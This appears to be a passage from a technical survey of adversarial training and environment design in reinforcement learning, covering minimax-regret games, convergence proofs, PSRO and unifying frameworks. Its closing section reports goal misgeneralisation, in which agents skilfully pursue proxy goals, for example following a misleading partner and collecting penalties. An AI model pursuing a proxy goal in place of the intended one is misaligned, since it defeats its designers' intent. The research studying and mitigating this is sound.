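Monette and colleagues' method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), applies the penalty idea to environment design. Its adversary is a list of probabilities $y$, one for each level in a buffer of stored levels, instead of a neural network. If $x$ stands for the policy's weights and $S_i(x)$ for its regret on level $i$, the game is

$$\min_x \max_y \; f(x,y), \qquad f(x,y) = \sum_i y_i S_i(x) + \alpha H(y)$$

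The first term is the expected regret, which is linear in $y$. The second is an entropy bonus, which makes the adversary's payoff strongly concave and keeps the adversary from putting all its weight on one level. The adversary's best reply is to make $y_i$ proportional to $e^{S_i/\alpha}$. With regrets of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20 and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the three levels get 73%, 27% and 0.2% of the training. Without the bonus, the first level would get all of it.

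The bonus also changes the game being solved. With $N$ levels, a policy that solves the new game perfectly can still have a largest regret up to $\alpha \log N$ above the smallest possible. The maze experiment with regret used 4,000 levels and $\alpha = 0.032$, so this gap could be as large as 0.27, with returns ranging from 0 to 1.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw levels according to $y$ and take a gradient step that improves the policy on them.
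2. Score every level in the buffer.
3. Take a gradient step that raises the adversary's payoff, then move $y$ to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) analyses training in which the adversary takes much larger steps than the policy. With equal steps, the players can cycle or diverge. If the policy moves slowly enough, the adversary's best reply also changes slowly, so the adversary can stay close to it. The policy then in effect descends $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, its payoff against a best-responding adversary. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extends the analysis to payoffs that are not smooth.

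Monette and colleagues showed that NCC meets the conditions of this result if the buffer and the episodes are finite, the policy network is smooth, and every action and every level keeps some minimum probability. Training then reaches a policy where the slope of $\Phi$ is below any chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. The guarantee covers the best policy visited during training, which may not be the last.

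The number of updates it allows for is enormous. The bound is of order

$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\epsilon^4}$$

where $\Delta$ is the possible improvement and $\ell$ measures how abruptly the slope can change. Suppose episodes last up to 250 steps, returns are at most 1, each action has a probability of at least 1%, and the network's two smoothness constants are both 1. Monette and colleagues' formula then gives an $\ell$ of about 21 million. With $\alpha = 0.032$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is of the order of $10^{27}$ updates. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, but this one clearly can't tell a designer how long to train.

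### How weak is a first-order equilibrium?

The end point of NCC's proof is an approximate **first-order Nash equilibrium**, a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ that satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_x f(x^*,y^*) \rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{y:\,\lVert y-y^*\rVert \le 1} \langle \nabla_y f(x^*,y^*),\, y-y^* \rangle \le \epsilon$$

The slope of each player's payoff is close to zero. This is nearly as good as a true equilibrium for the adversary, because its payoff is concave and so has only one peak. It is a much weaker guarantee for the policy, whose payoff can also be flat at a poor local optimum or on a plateau.

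For example, suppose the buffer holds one locked maze, and the policy picks up the key with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its regret is $1-p$, and the slope of the regret with respect to $x$ has size $p(1-p)$, which is also the maze's learnability. At $p = 0.001$ the slope is just under 0.001, so the policy passes the test with $\epsilon = 0.01$ even though its regret is 0.999.

Stronger targets cannot be reached in general. Lin and colleagues note that finding the global minimum of $\Phi$ is NP-hard. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) adds that even a local Nash equilibrium may not exist when neither player's payoff is well behaved. But the guarantee that a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level requires a true equilibrium, which NCC's proof does not establish.

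### Where the experiments leave the proof

NCC matched or beat the other methods in all three of Monette and colleagues' test environments. The table shows the score that worked best in each, and some of the settings.

| | Mazes | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Regret | Learnability | Generalised learnability |
| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | 0.032 | 0 | 0.05 at first, then falling |
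| Buffer | Changes during training | Changes during training | Fixed |
| Adversary's step size, relative to the policy's | 5 times | 100 times | 100 times |

The maze experiment is closest to the theory because exact regret is available and the game is zero-sum. But the proof doesn't cover it, since new levels keep replacing low-scoring ones in the buffer and the policy trains with PPO instead of plain gradient steps. Monette and colleagues dropped some of the proof's assumptions because keeping them made the results worse.

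The biggest improvement came in XLand-Minigrid, where the entropy weight was zero, so the adversary's payoff was not strongly concave. With learnability as the score, the game was not zero-sum either, because both players can gain at once. If a policy's success rate on a level rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its return goes up and the level's learnability rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The convergence theorem does not apply under these conditions. The experiments are therefore good evidence that learning how much weight to give each level helps, but weak evidence that the convergence theorem explains the gains.

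Craftax has no clear line between success and failure, so Monette and colleagues generalised learnability. For a success-or-failure task, $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the outcome. Their new score starts from the standard deviation of the returns on a level, $\sigma_i$. On its own this favours some levels where the policy does very badly, so they multiply it by a bell curve centred on the buffer's average return:

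$$S_i = \sigma_i \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_i \mid \mu, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the policy's mean return on the level, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these means across the buffer. Suppose $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 4$. If a level's returns have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, its mean is $2\sigma$ below $\mu$, so the bell curve cuts its score by a factor of about 7. A level whose returns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of only 3 scores more than four times as high.

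### A case where the equilibrium is real

In **linear-quadratic problems**, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the costs are squares:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B u_t + C w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = Q s_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$$

The policy chooses $u_t$ to keep the total cost low, and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w_t$ to raise it. The last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) studies these problems with policies that are linear in the state. The cost is neither convex nor concave in the players' parameters, but under standard conditions every point where both players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium.

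Even here, the alternating updates of RARL can fail. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step if neither the policy nor the adversary acts. The starting policy reduces this factor to 0.63, so without disturbances the state shrinks towards zero. At each step, the penalty on the state and the policy's actions adds 22.2 times the squared state to the adversary's payoff. The disturbances needed to keep the state from shrinking subtract only 12.6 times the squared state. The adversary's payoff therefore has no upper limit, and training it makes the system unstable.

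A stronger starting policy gives the adversary a finite best reply, but training the policy too much against that reply also leads to instability. The adversary's effort is subtracted from the policy's cost, so if the adversary's rule is fixed and its pushes grow with the state, the policy can lower its total cost by letting the state grow.

Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore let the policy take one small step at a time and retrain the adversary fully after each. They proved that this method converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of policy updates, and that the system stays stable throughout. The starting policy must already limit the effect of disturbances, with an H-infinity norm below 1. When they lowered the norm of the unsuitable starting policy in the first example before training, even simple alternating updates reached the equilibrium.

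*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence, on linear-quadratic problems, of an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. It uses the fact that a learner with a particular aversion to risk faces the same problem as one with an adversary, and its proof assumes exact gradients.

### Letting the learner move first

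A designer normally fixes a policy before it is tested in the world. In a **Stackelberg game**, a leader likewise commits to a strategy before a follower plays a best response. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) notes that such a game has an equilibrium whenever the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which for network weights means closed and bounded. The payoff need not be convex or concave.

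Suppose the learner picks a controller setting $x$ and the adversary picks a friction level $y$, both between 0 and 1. The learner minimises the loss $(x-y)^2$ and the adversary maximises it. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the learner's best response is to match $y$, and the adversary can then raise the loss by changing $y$. If the learner has to commit first, its best choice is 0.5, which keeps the loss at or below 0.25.

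Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, make the policy the leader. Their adversary maximises a weighted sum of the best achievable return and the policy's return with a minus sign:

$$(1-c)\,\max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - c\,U_\theta(\pi)$$

With $c = 1$ the adversary minimises return, and with $c = 1/2$ it maximises regret. A second learner estimates the best achievable return, as in PAIRED.

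The policy's update takes the adversary's response into account. In the earlier game with payoff $xy - y^2/2$, the ordinary slope for the learner is $y$, which may point the wrong way if the adversary hasn't yet adjusted to $x$. The adversary's best reply is $y = x$, so a change in $x$ changes $y by the same amount. Adding this effect gives a slope of $y + (x-y) = x$. With a step size of 0.1, $x$ shrinks by 10% with each update, and the learner doesn't circle.

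For neural networks, this update is guaranteed to converge only locally. It also requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gets a similar effect by differentiating through the few steps an attacker takes to build its disturbance.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. When the adversary was trained to minimise return and updated three times for every policy update, it learned to block the lane within about 20 rounds. The policy then drove to the end of the ramp every time and never recovered. With the Stackelberg method at $c = 1/2$, the policy learned to cross quickly to the far lane and handled new levels of aggression much better.

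The failed run had converged, so convergence alone is a poor goal. The run also shows a risk of using the fast adversaries that the proofs require. Lee and Lee likewise attribute some of RARL's instability to adversaries that learn faster than the policy. A fast adversary helps only if its objective leaves the policy something to learn.

The highway comparison changed both the adversary's objective and the learning rule. A second experiment, in which a lunar lander's commands arrive late, tested the two changes separately. With $c$ fixed at 1/2, the Stackelberg update gave steadier training and less variable results than ordinary alternating updates. The objective also mattered. Setting $c$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the policy too cautious and 0 left it fragile. Each result comes from only five training runs.

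### What newer proofs cover

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that gradient training can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium between two neural networks if they are wide enough and the payoff has a suitable structure. The width needed grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that an idealised driving game converges to a unique equilibrium. As in NCC, a regularising term smooths the adversary's choice. Each update then brings any two estimates of the state values closer together, so repeated updates reach the same values from any starting estimate. The proof assumes exact updates, which a network trained on sampled drives doesn't make.

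*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) shows that in some games with many states, a small enough gradient guarantees an approximate equilibrium. Its convergence proof relies on a potential function, a single quantity that tracks every player's gains. The proof is therefore poorly suited to a learner and its adversary, because a potential function suits players whose interests are largely shared.

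For a single learner, gradient descent reaches the global optimum under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the loss to be steep wherever it is far from its minimum. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) reports that the condition does not guarantee convergence when two players train against each other.

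## Can one game describe multi-task, meta-, transfer and robust learning?

Researchers have separate names for several ways of preparing a policy for more than one environment. **Multi-task learning** trains one policy to do well on a fixed list of tasks. **Transfer learning** trains a policy on some tasks to improve its performance on others. **Meta-learning** trains a policy to adapt to a task with only a little practice. **Robust learning** trains a policy for the worst case. A task here is what this report has so far called a level, such as running at a particular speed.

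Two workshop papers from 2022 propose that all or most of these methods are versions of one game. If so, a solver or a theorem for that game would apply to all of them.

### Five settings

Yang and colleagues call their version GiRL. The learner plays against an adversary that can change how often each task comes up. The designer fixes five things:

1. The training tasks.
2. The adversary's budget, which limits how far it can shift the task probabilities.
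3. The number of trials $K$ that the learner gets on a task, with a chance to adapt between them.
4. The weight $w_k$ of each trial in the final score.
5. The adversary's rationality $\beta$, which determines whether it uses its budget to hurt the learner.

In the notation used so far, the game against a fully rational adversary is

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_i p_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, U_i^{(k)}(\pi)$$

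Here $p_i$ is the probability of task $i$, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of distributions that the budget allows, and $U_i^{(k)}(\pi)$ is the expected return on the $k$-th trial of task $i$. The familiar methods follow from different settings:

- **Multi-task learning** has a budget of zero and one trial. The formula reduces to the average return over a fixed distribution of tasks, as in domain randomisation.
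- **Meta-learning** also has a budget of zero, but it has several trials and puts most of the weight on the later ones.
- **Transfer learning** needs a positive budget, because the tasks that matter in the end are not the ones that dominated training.
- **Robust learning** has one trial, a positive budget and a rational adversary.

The trial weights can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy earns 6 on each of two trials, while another earns 2 on the first and, after adapting, 9 on the second. The policy that adapts is better only if the second trial carries more than 4/7 of the total weight.

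The paper is inconsistent about the fifth setting, $\beta$. Its formula and its table of settings make the adversary rational when $\beta = 0$, but its fourth section says the adversary is rational when $\beta = 1$. This matters for transfer learning, which the table describes with a positive budget and $\beta = 1$. Under the formula, the budget then has no effect, so the task distribution never changes and there is no difference between the tasks the learner trained on and those it has to transfer to. If $\beta = 1$ means rational instead, transfer learning becomes preparation for the worst allowed shift, which is much closer to robust learning than to what most people mean by transfer.

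### Growing a small game into a large one

Yang and colleagues solve the game with a modified form of **policy-space response oracles** (PSRO), a method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017. PSRO avoids writing out the full payoff table. As *COvolve* describes it, the method starts with a short list of strategies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Keep a list of the strategies found so far for each player.
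2. Play every strategy on one list against every strategy on the other, and record the payoffs in a table.
3. Compute how a player should mix the strategies on its list.
4. Train a new strategy for the opponent that does as well as possible against this mixture, and add it to the opponent's list.

The earlier example of three policies and three levels is small enough to follow by hand. P1 earns 10, 0 and 2 on levels A, B and C, P2 earns 3 on all of them, and P3 earns 7, 4 and 0. Suppose the learner starts with P1 and the environment player with level A. The environment player's best reply to P1 is level B, and the learner's best reply to level B is P3. The method then continues as follows:

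| Policies listed | Levels listed | Learner's best mixture | Guaranteed return on the listed levels | Best reply still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P3 | A, B | P3 | 4 | Level C, where P3 earns 0 |
| P1, P3 | A, B, C | 2/3 P1, 1/3 P3 | 1.33 | P2, which earns 3 |
| P1, P2, P3 | A, B, C | P2 | 3 | None |

In the first row, P3 is the equilibrium choice and guarantees a return of 4 on levels A and B, but its return on level C is 0. An equilibrium over a list of levels guarantees nothing on levels missing from the list, so the method depends on finding good best replies.

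This small game needed every strategy. In larger games, the lists can hopefully stay short because most strategies are never a best reply to anything. Another advantage is that the opponent stays fixed while each new strategy trains, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

GiRL makes two main changes to this method. The first is that the learner finds a new policy using model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on any one task produce a good policy. The adversary's options are the tasks.

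The second change concerns the adversary's mixture. In **replicator dynamics**, a rule borrowed from models of evolution, a strategy's share grows when it does better than average. The adversary does well where the learner does badly, so the rule is

$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,\big(\bar{U} - U_i\big)$$

where $U_i$ is the learner's return on task $i$ and $\bar{U}$ is its average return under the current mixture. Left alone, this can push all the probability onto the single worst task. GiRL therefore adds a cap that no task's probability may exceed. For example, suppose the cap is 0.4 and an update gives four tasks probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The first has to give up 0.15. Sharing this equally among the others gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

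### What the cap does

With 20 tasks, a cap of 0.1 forces the adversary to spread its probability over at least ten of them. It does the most harm by giving 10% to each of the learner's ten worst tasks, so the learner's score is its average return on those ten. A cap of 0.3 lets the adversary put 90% of the probability on the three worst tasks and the remaining 10% on the fourth.

The cap therefore moves the game between two of the decision rules discussed earlier. At 0.05, every task must have equal weight, which is the equal-weights rule. At 1, the adversary can pick the single worst task, which is maximin return. For example, suppose one policy earns 10 on 16 tasks and 0 on the other four, while a second earns 7 on all 20:

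| Cap | First policy's score | Second policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 7 |

The second policy is better once the cap exceeds 0.075. Using a cap is a simple way to apply Hurwicz's advice to be cautious only about plausible distributions. A designer may find it easier to say "no task will make up more than 10% of cases" than to describe those distributions directly.

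### GiRL on a simulated ant

Yang and colleagues tested GiRL on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" that had to move at a given velocity in one set of tasks and reach a given position in another. The baseline was MAML without an adversary. The table gives returns on the velocity tasks with no adaptation during the test. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Training | Test cap of 0.1 | Test cap of 0.3 |
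|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −46 | −78 |
| GiRL, trained with a cap of 0.3 | −22 | −30 |

Every distribution that satisfies the lower cap also satisfies the higher one, so a worst-case score can't improve when the cap rises. The size of the drop is the important result, and it was 32 points for the baseline but only 8 for GiRL. GiRL also scored higher than the baseline at the lower cap, so on these tasks its caution wasn't a disadvantage against the weaker adversary.

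The results on the position tasks were much worse. One variant of GiRL, which doesn't reinitialise the network before training each new policy, trailed the baseline in 20 of 27 comparisons. An equilibrium strategy can't lose to another policy under the cap for which it is the equilibrium. The frequent losses therefore suggest that training had not come close to an equilibrium, though some may come from testing under a different cap. Failure to reach equilibrium also limits the guarantees for PAIRED and robust PLR.

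Another reason for caution is that each result comes from only three training runs. GiRL also finishes with several policies while the baseline has one, so some of GiRL's advantage may come from having more than one to choose from. A fairer comparison would give the baseline the same number of policies.

A bigger limitation is that all the test tasks were also training tasks. The tests measured how well the ant coped when the mix of familiar tasks changed, such as when the speeds it found hardest became the most common, but not how well it coped with a speed it had never practised. Kirk and colleagues focus on unseen tasks, partly because deep reinforcement learning often isn't safe or efficient enough to keep learning after deployment. Yang and colleagues leave them to future work. Although their title refers to generalisation, their experiments test reweighting, which is useful but considerably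 easier than the transfer to new levels measured in CoinRun or Procgen.

### A third player who sets the payoffs

In the second proposal, *Generalization Games for Reinforcement Learning*, Diaz, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) recast the decision process itself as a game against nature, in the tradition of Milnor's paper. They treat nature as a full player, and argue that this accounts for training methods that learn or randomise the transition probabilities and starting states.

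To cover the remaining methods, which change the reward, Diaz and colleagues add a third player, the **principal**, who can alter the payoffs of both the learner and nature. The idea comes from **mechanism design**, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game, such as an auction, so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out in 2017 that designing environments for reinforcement learning resembles mechanism design.

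In the two-armed maze, the goal is worth 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the equilibrium policy searches left two thirds of the time. It therefore finds a goal on the right only a third of the time. A principal who cares about finding the goal wherever it is could add 1 to the reward for finding it on the left. The goal would then be worth 2 in either arm, so the new equilibrium policy would search each arm half the time. Its lowest success rate would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, but its guaranteed return, measured by the original rewards, would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

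A principal can also change the environment player's payoffs. The main idea of UED, replacing an adversary that minimises return with one that maximises regret, would fit this description. GiRL has no equivalent setting, because its adversary can only move probability between tasks.

Changing payoffs can be expensive when someone has to pay for the changes. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a principal who guides an agent through payments, and extends the method to several agents in social dilemmas, where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Earlier work on such dilemmas typically changed the agents' rewards without considering by how much. The paper instead looks for the smallest change that produces cooperation, and tests the method on the Coin Game, a standard social dilemma. A designer training a policy in a simulator doesn't pay the agent, so the size of the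 change matters less than whether the policy still does what the original reward was for.

In a preliminary experiment, Diaz and colleagues also removed parts of the framework to see which ones mattered. A simpler combination of the players' objectives generalised zero-shot about as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better, with almost two orders of magnitude fewer samples. If this held up across many environments, it would be a strong argument for the framework. But since a simplified version did this well, the result is also some evidence that the full three-player game isn't necessary for good results in practice.

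Diaz continued to work on the idea in a 2024 workshop paper with Joel Leibo and Liam Paull, *Milnor-Myerson Games and The Principles of Artificial Principal-Agent Problems*. The title refers to Milnor and Roger Myerson, a founder of mechanism design.

### Policies and environments written as programs

*COvolve* doesn't set out to unify anything, but it applies PSRO to a very different kind of player. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes both the policies and the environments as Python programs. Each round works as follows:

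1. The language model writes several variations of an earlier policy. The system runs them on the newest level and keeps the best.
2. The system runs every stored policy on every stored level for 100 episodes and records the success rates in a table.
3. A linear programme finds the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst level.
4. The language model writes several variations of the newest level. The system keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

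Suppose an old policy always succeeds on an old level and always fails on a new one, while a new policy succeeds 30% of the time on the old level and 80% on the new one. The linear programme uses the new policy two thirds of the time:

| Choice of policy | Old level | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Newest policy only | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Each policy half the time | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 0.53 | 0.53 |

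The equilibrium mixture performs best in the worst case, although using only the newest policy gives a slightly higher average. The mixture protects against **forgetting**, in which a policy loses old skills while learning new ones. In the experiments, the newest policies often lost performance on earlier levels, and the mixture preserved that performance by giving some probability to older policies.

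Step 1 differs from PSRO because each new policy responds only to the newest level, not to the environment player's equilibrium mixture. In the example of P1, P2 and P3, P2 entered the list because it did best against a mixture of levels B and C. It is not the best policy on level B alone, so a method that responds to one level at a time could miss policies like it.

Mixing is also a strange way to handle levels that a policy can tell apart. The mazes and the navigation task in these experiments are fully visible, so a single program could check which kind of level it is in and use the appropriate routine. In the example, it would succeed 100% of the time on the old level and 80% on the new one. Randomising here mostly makes up for the lack of one good general policy, unlike in the two-armed maze, where the goal was out of sight.

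The researchers tested the results on three standard mazes and on a simulated town not used in training. The table gives average success rates over two runs.

| Test | Newest policy only | All policies equally | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| New town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The newest policy was already perfect in the mazes, so these tests can't show any benefit from the equilibrium. The two differed only in the driving test, where a lead of 0.09 means little with two runs and standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05. The test mazes, which had at most one locked door, were also much easier than the levels the system had created, which often required several keys in the right order. The policies had clearly not just memorised their training levels, but they only had to transfer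 from hard mazes to easier ones.

The sequence of levels seems to matter. The language model consistently failed to write a successful policy directly for the hardest level in each domain. These direct attempts probably involved fewer rounds of revision, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the curriculum. With GPT-4.1, an older model, the levels were simpler and the policies weaker, but the equilibrium mixture still did better than the newest policy across the stored levels.

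The environment player in COvolve minimises the agent's success, so without hand-written checks it could write impossible levels. In the mazes, for example, a search has to confirm that the agent can collect the keys and reach the goal, and the program retries up to 1,000 times if the search fails. Someone has to write new checks for each domain, whereas a regret-seeking objective would discourage impossible levels automatically. The paper suggests minimax regret as a next step.

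*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* applies the same approach to combinatorial optimisation, where one language-model player writes solvers and the other writes problem instances. Solvers from this game generalised substantially better, including to instances from other distributions, than solvers from the same program search trained on a fixed set of instances. This comparison is more informative than COvolve's because it isolates the effect of an opponent that adapts.

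Theory is further behind. Programs have no gradients, so the convergence results for gradient training don't apply to them. Lehre and Lin's *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Game* describes theoretical understanding of co-evolutionary algorithms as still limited. It gives the first rigorous analysis of how long one type of these algorithms takes on zero-sum games with binary strategies, which are far simpler than programs written by a language model.

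### Predictions or notation?

Describing two problems with the same formula is easy and proves very little by itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) offers a useful standard for such comparisons by distinguishing three cases. Two models may be the same object under different names, a theorem may translate one into the other while preserving the values of strategies and therefore the solutions, or the models may only look alike. Garrido-Merchán warns that the literature often presents the third case as the first.

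GiRL describes multi-task learning as a game in which the adversary has no budget and therefore no choices to make. This description is correct, but it adds nothing new to our understanding of multi-task learning.

GiRL describes robust learning less well. Its adversary chooses the mix of tasks before an episode starts, while the opponent in a rectangular robust Markov decision process can choose different physics at every step. In the earlier example of the ramp and the slope, the rectangular opponent made the learner take the detour by combining high friction on one with low friction on the other. If GiRL's two tasks are low friction everywhere and high friction everywhere, its adversary can't combine them within an episode, and the learner should keep to the original route. The two games have different solutions, so one can't replace the other.

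A designer could try to fix this by treating every possible plan for the opponent as a separate task. The formula would then cover robust adversarial reinforcement learning. But with ten possible pushes at each of 100 time steps, there would be $10^{100}$ tasks, even before allowing the pushes to depend on what the robot does. That is too many for a solver that keeps a probability for each task.

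The framework makes some testable predictions. If training works, a policy trained under a given cap should be the best one when the test uses the same cap, and its relative performance should fall as the two caps move apart. The velocity results give some support to the broader claim that training against a stronger adversary reduces the drop in performance when the mix of tasks shifts, but the position results give much less. Yang and colleagues also tested only one configuration of the five settings, so their experiments can't show that the framework predicts how the other methods compare.

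The configuration they did test, which combines meta-learning with an adversary, is probably the best argument for their approach, because listing the settings side by side makes such combinations easy to see. A shared formalism also lets researchers reuse solvers, as they did when they took PSRO from multi-agent learning to simulated robots and then to programs. These benefits are real, but they come from good notation. Researchers have not yet used either proposal to predict a result about one method from what they knew about another.

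## Does playing the game teach the intended goal?

A policy can fail in a new level without losing any of its skill. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn almost the same reward, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. If it does, then in a maze with the cheese somewhere else, it will reach the corner as skilfully as before and ignore the cheese. This is **goal misgeneralisation**. The policy stays capable in new levels but pursues a **proxy goal**, which matched the intended goal in training but no longer does.

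*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the trained policies still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that lacks skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own rewards. Moving at random would usually have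 scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that measures which normally improve generalisation may do harm when a policy has learned the wrong goal, because the policy gets better at pursuing it. Training against an adversary can make policies more capable, so it matters whether the training also corrects their goals.

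### One maze in a hundred

Suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those mazes and 1 in the rest, so its average is 0.99. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a designer would probably accept this average as near-optimal. But a regret-seeking adversary can choose to offer mazes only from the 1%. The policy's regret there is 1, the highest possible, and the policy can lower it only by going to the cheese.

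Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues turned this argument into two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A level separates the two goals if some policy perfect for the proxy loses more than an amount $C$ of the true return. On all other levels, every policy perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of separating levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. A rise from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ is a **proxy-distinguishing distribution shift**.

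The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as in domain randomisation. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one such policy is perfect for the proxy in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return. For example, if 90% of the real mazes have the cheese elsewhere, the corner-seeking policy averages only 0.1. The theorem shows that this policy can meet the training criterion, but whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

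The second theorem concerns a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible. For any distribution over the level space, this policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, and the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and so is its average regret.

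The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the designer doesn't need to know what it is. But with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first theorem requires only an average loss of at most 0.01, while the second requires a loss of at most 0.01 on every level, including levels that come up once in a million. Finding such a policy is most of the difficulty, and the second theorem assumes it has already been found.

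Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for an imperfect adversary. If its levels always come within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the possible loss rises to $\varepsilon + \eta$. In the maze example, an adversary that can't find separating levels may have an $\eta$ of 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. They also proved a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible distribution has a maximum regret within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, whatever method produced it.

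The guarantee is weaker when the policy can't see the whole level. The most it can lose, compared with the best policy that has the same view, is then

$$\varepsilon + g, \qquad g = \min_\pi \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) \;-\; \min_\pi \text{Regret}_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

The last term is the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve in deployment. Suppose the level space includes two mazes that look identical because the cheese is out of sight. It is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the mouse gets one try. No policy can bring its maximum regret below 0.5. Suppose also that a mouse chooses a side at random in these mazes and, in half of all ordinary episodes, ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Its maximum regret is still 0.5, the lowest possible. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, $g$ is 0.5 and this behaviour is consistent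 with the guarantee. The cause is the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described, and their refinement of minimax regret is a possible remedy.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three worlds on 13-by-13 grids, all fully visible to the policy.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Usual training level | Separating level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
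| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a sensible habit, but with ten keys and three chests it wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of separating levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each policy on 256 levels, most of them separating. Policies trained with domain randomisation learned the intended goal only when the share reached about 10% in the corner world and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish world. Below those shares, they still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the test levels, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

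ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three worlds at every positive share of levels that separated the goals. This is impressive because such levels were so rare. The generator supplied 256 new levels for every 32,768 training steps, or about 1.6 million levels in a run of 200 million steps. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of these separated the goals.

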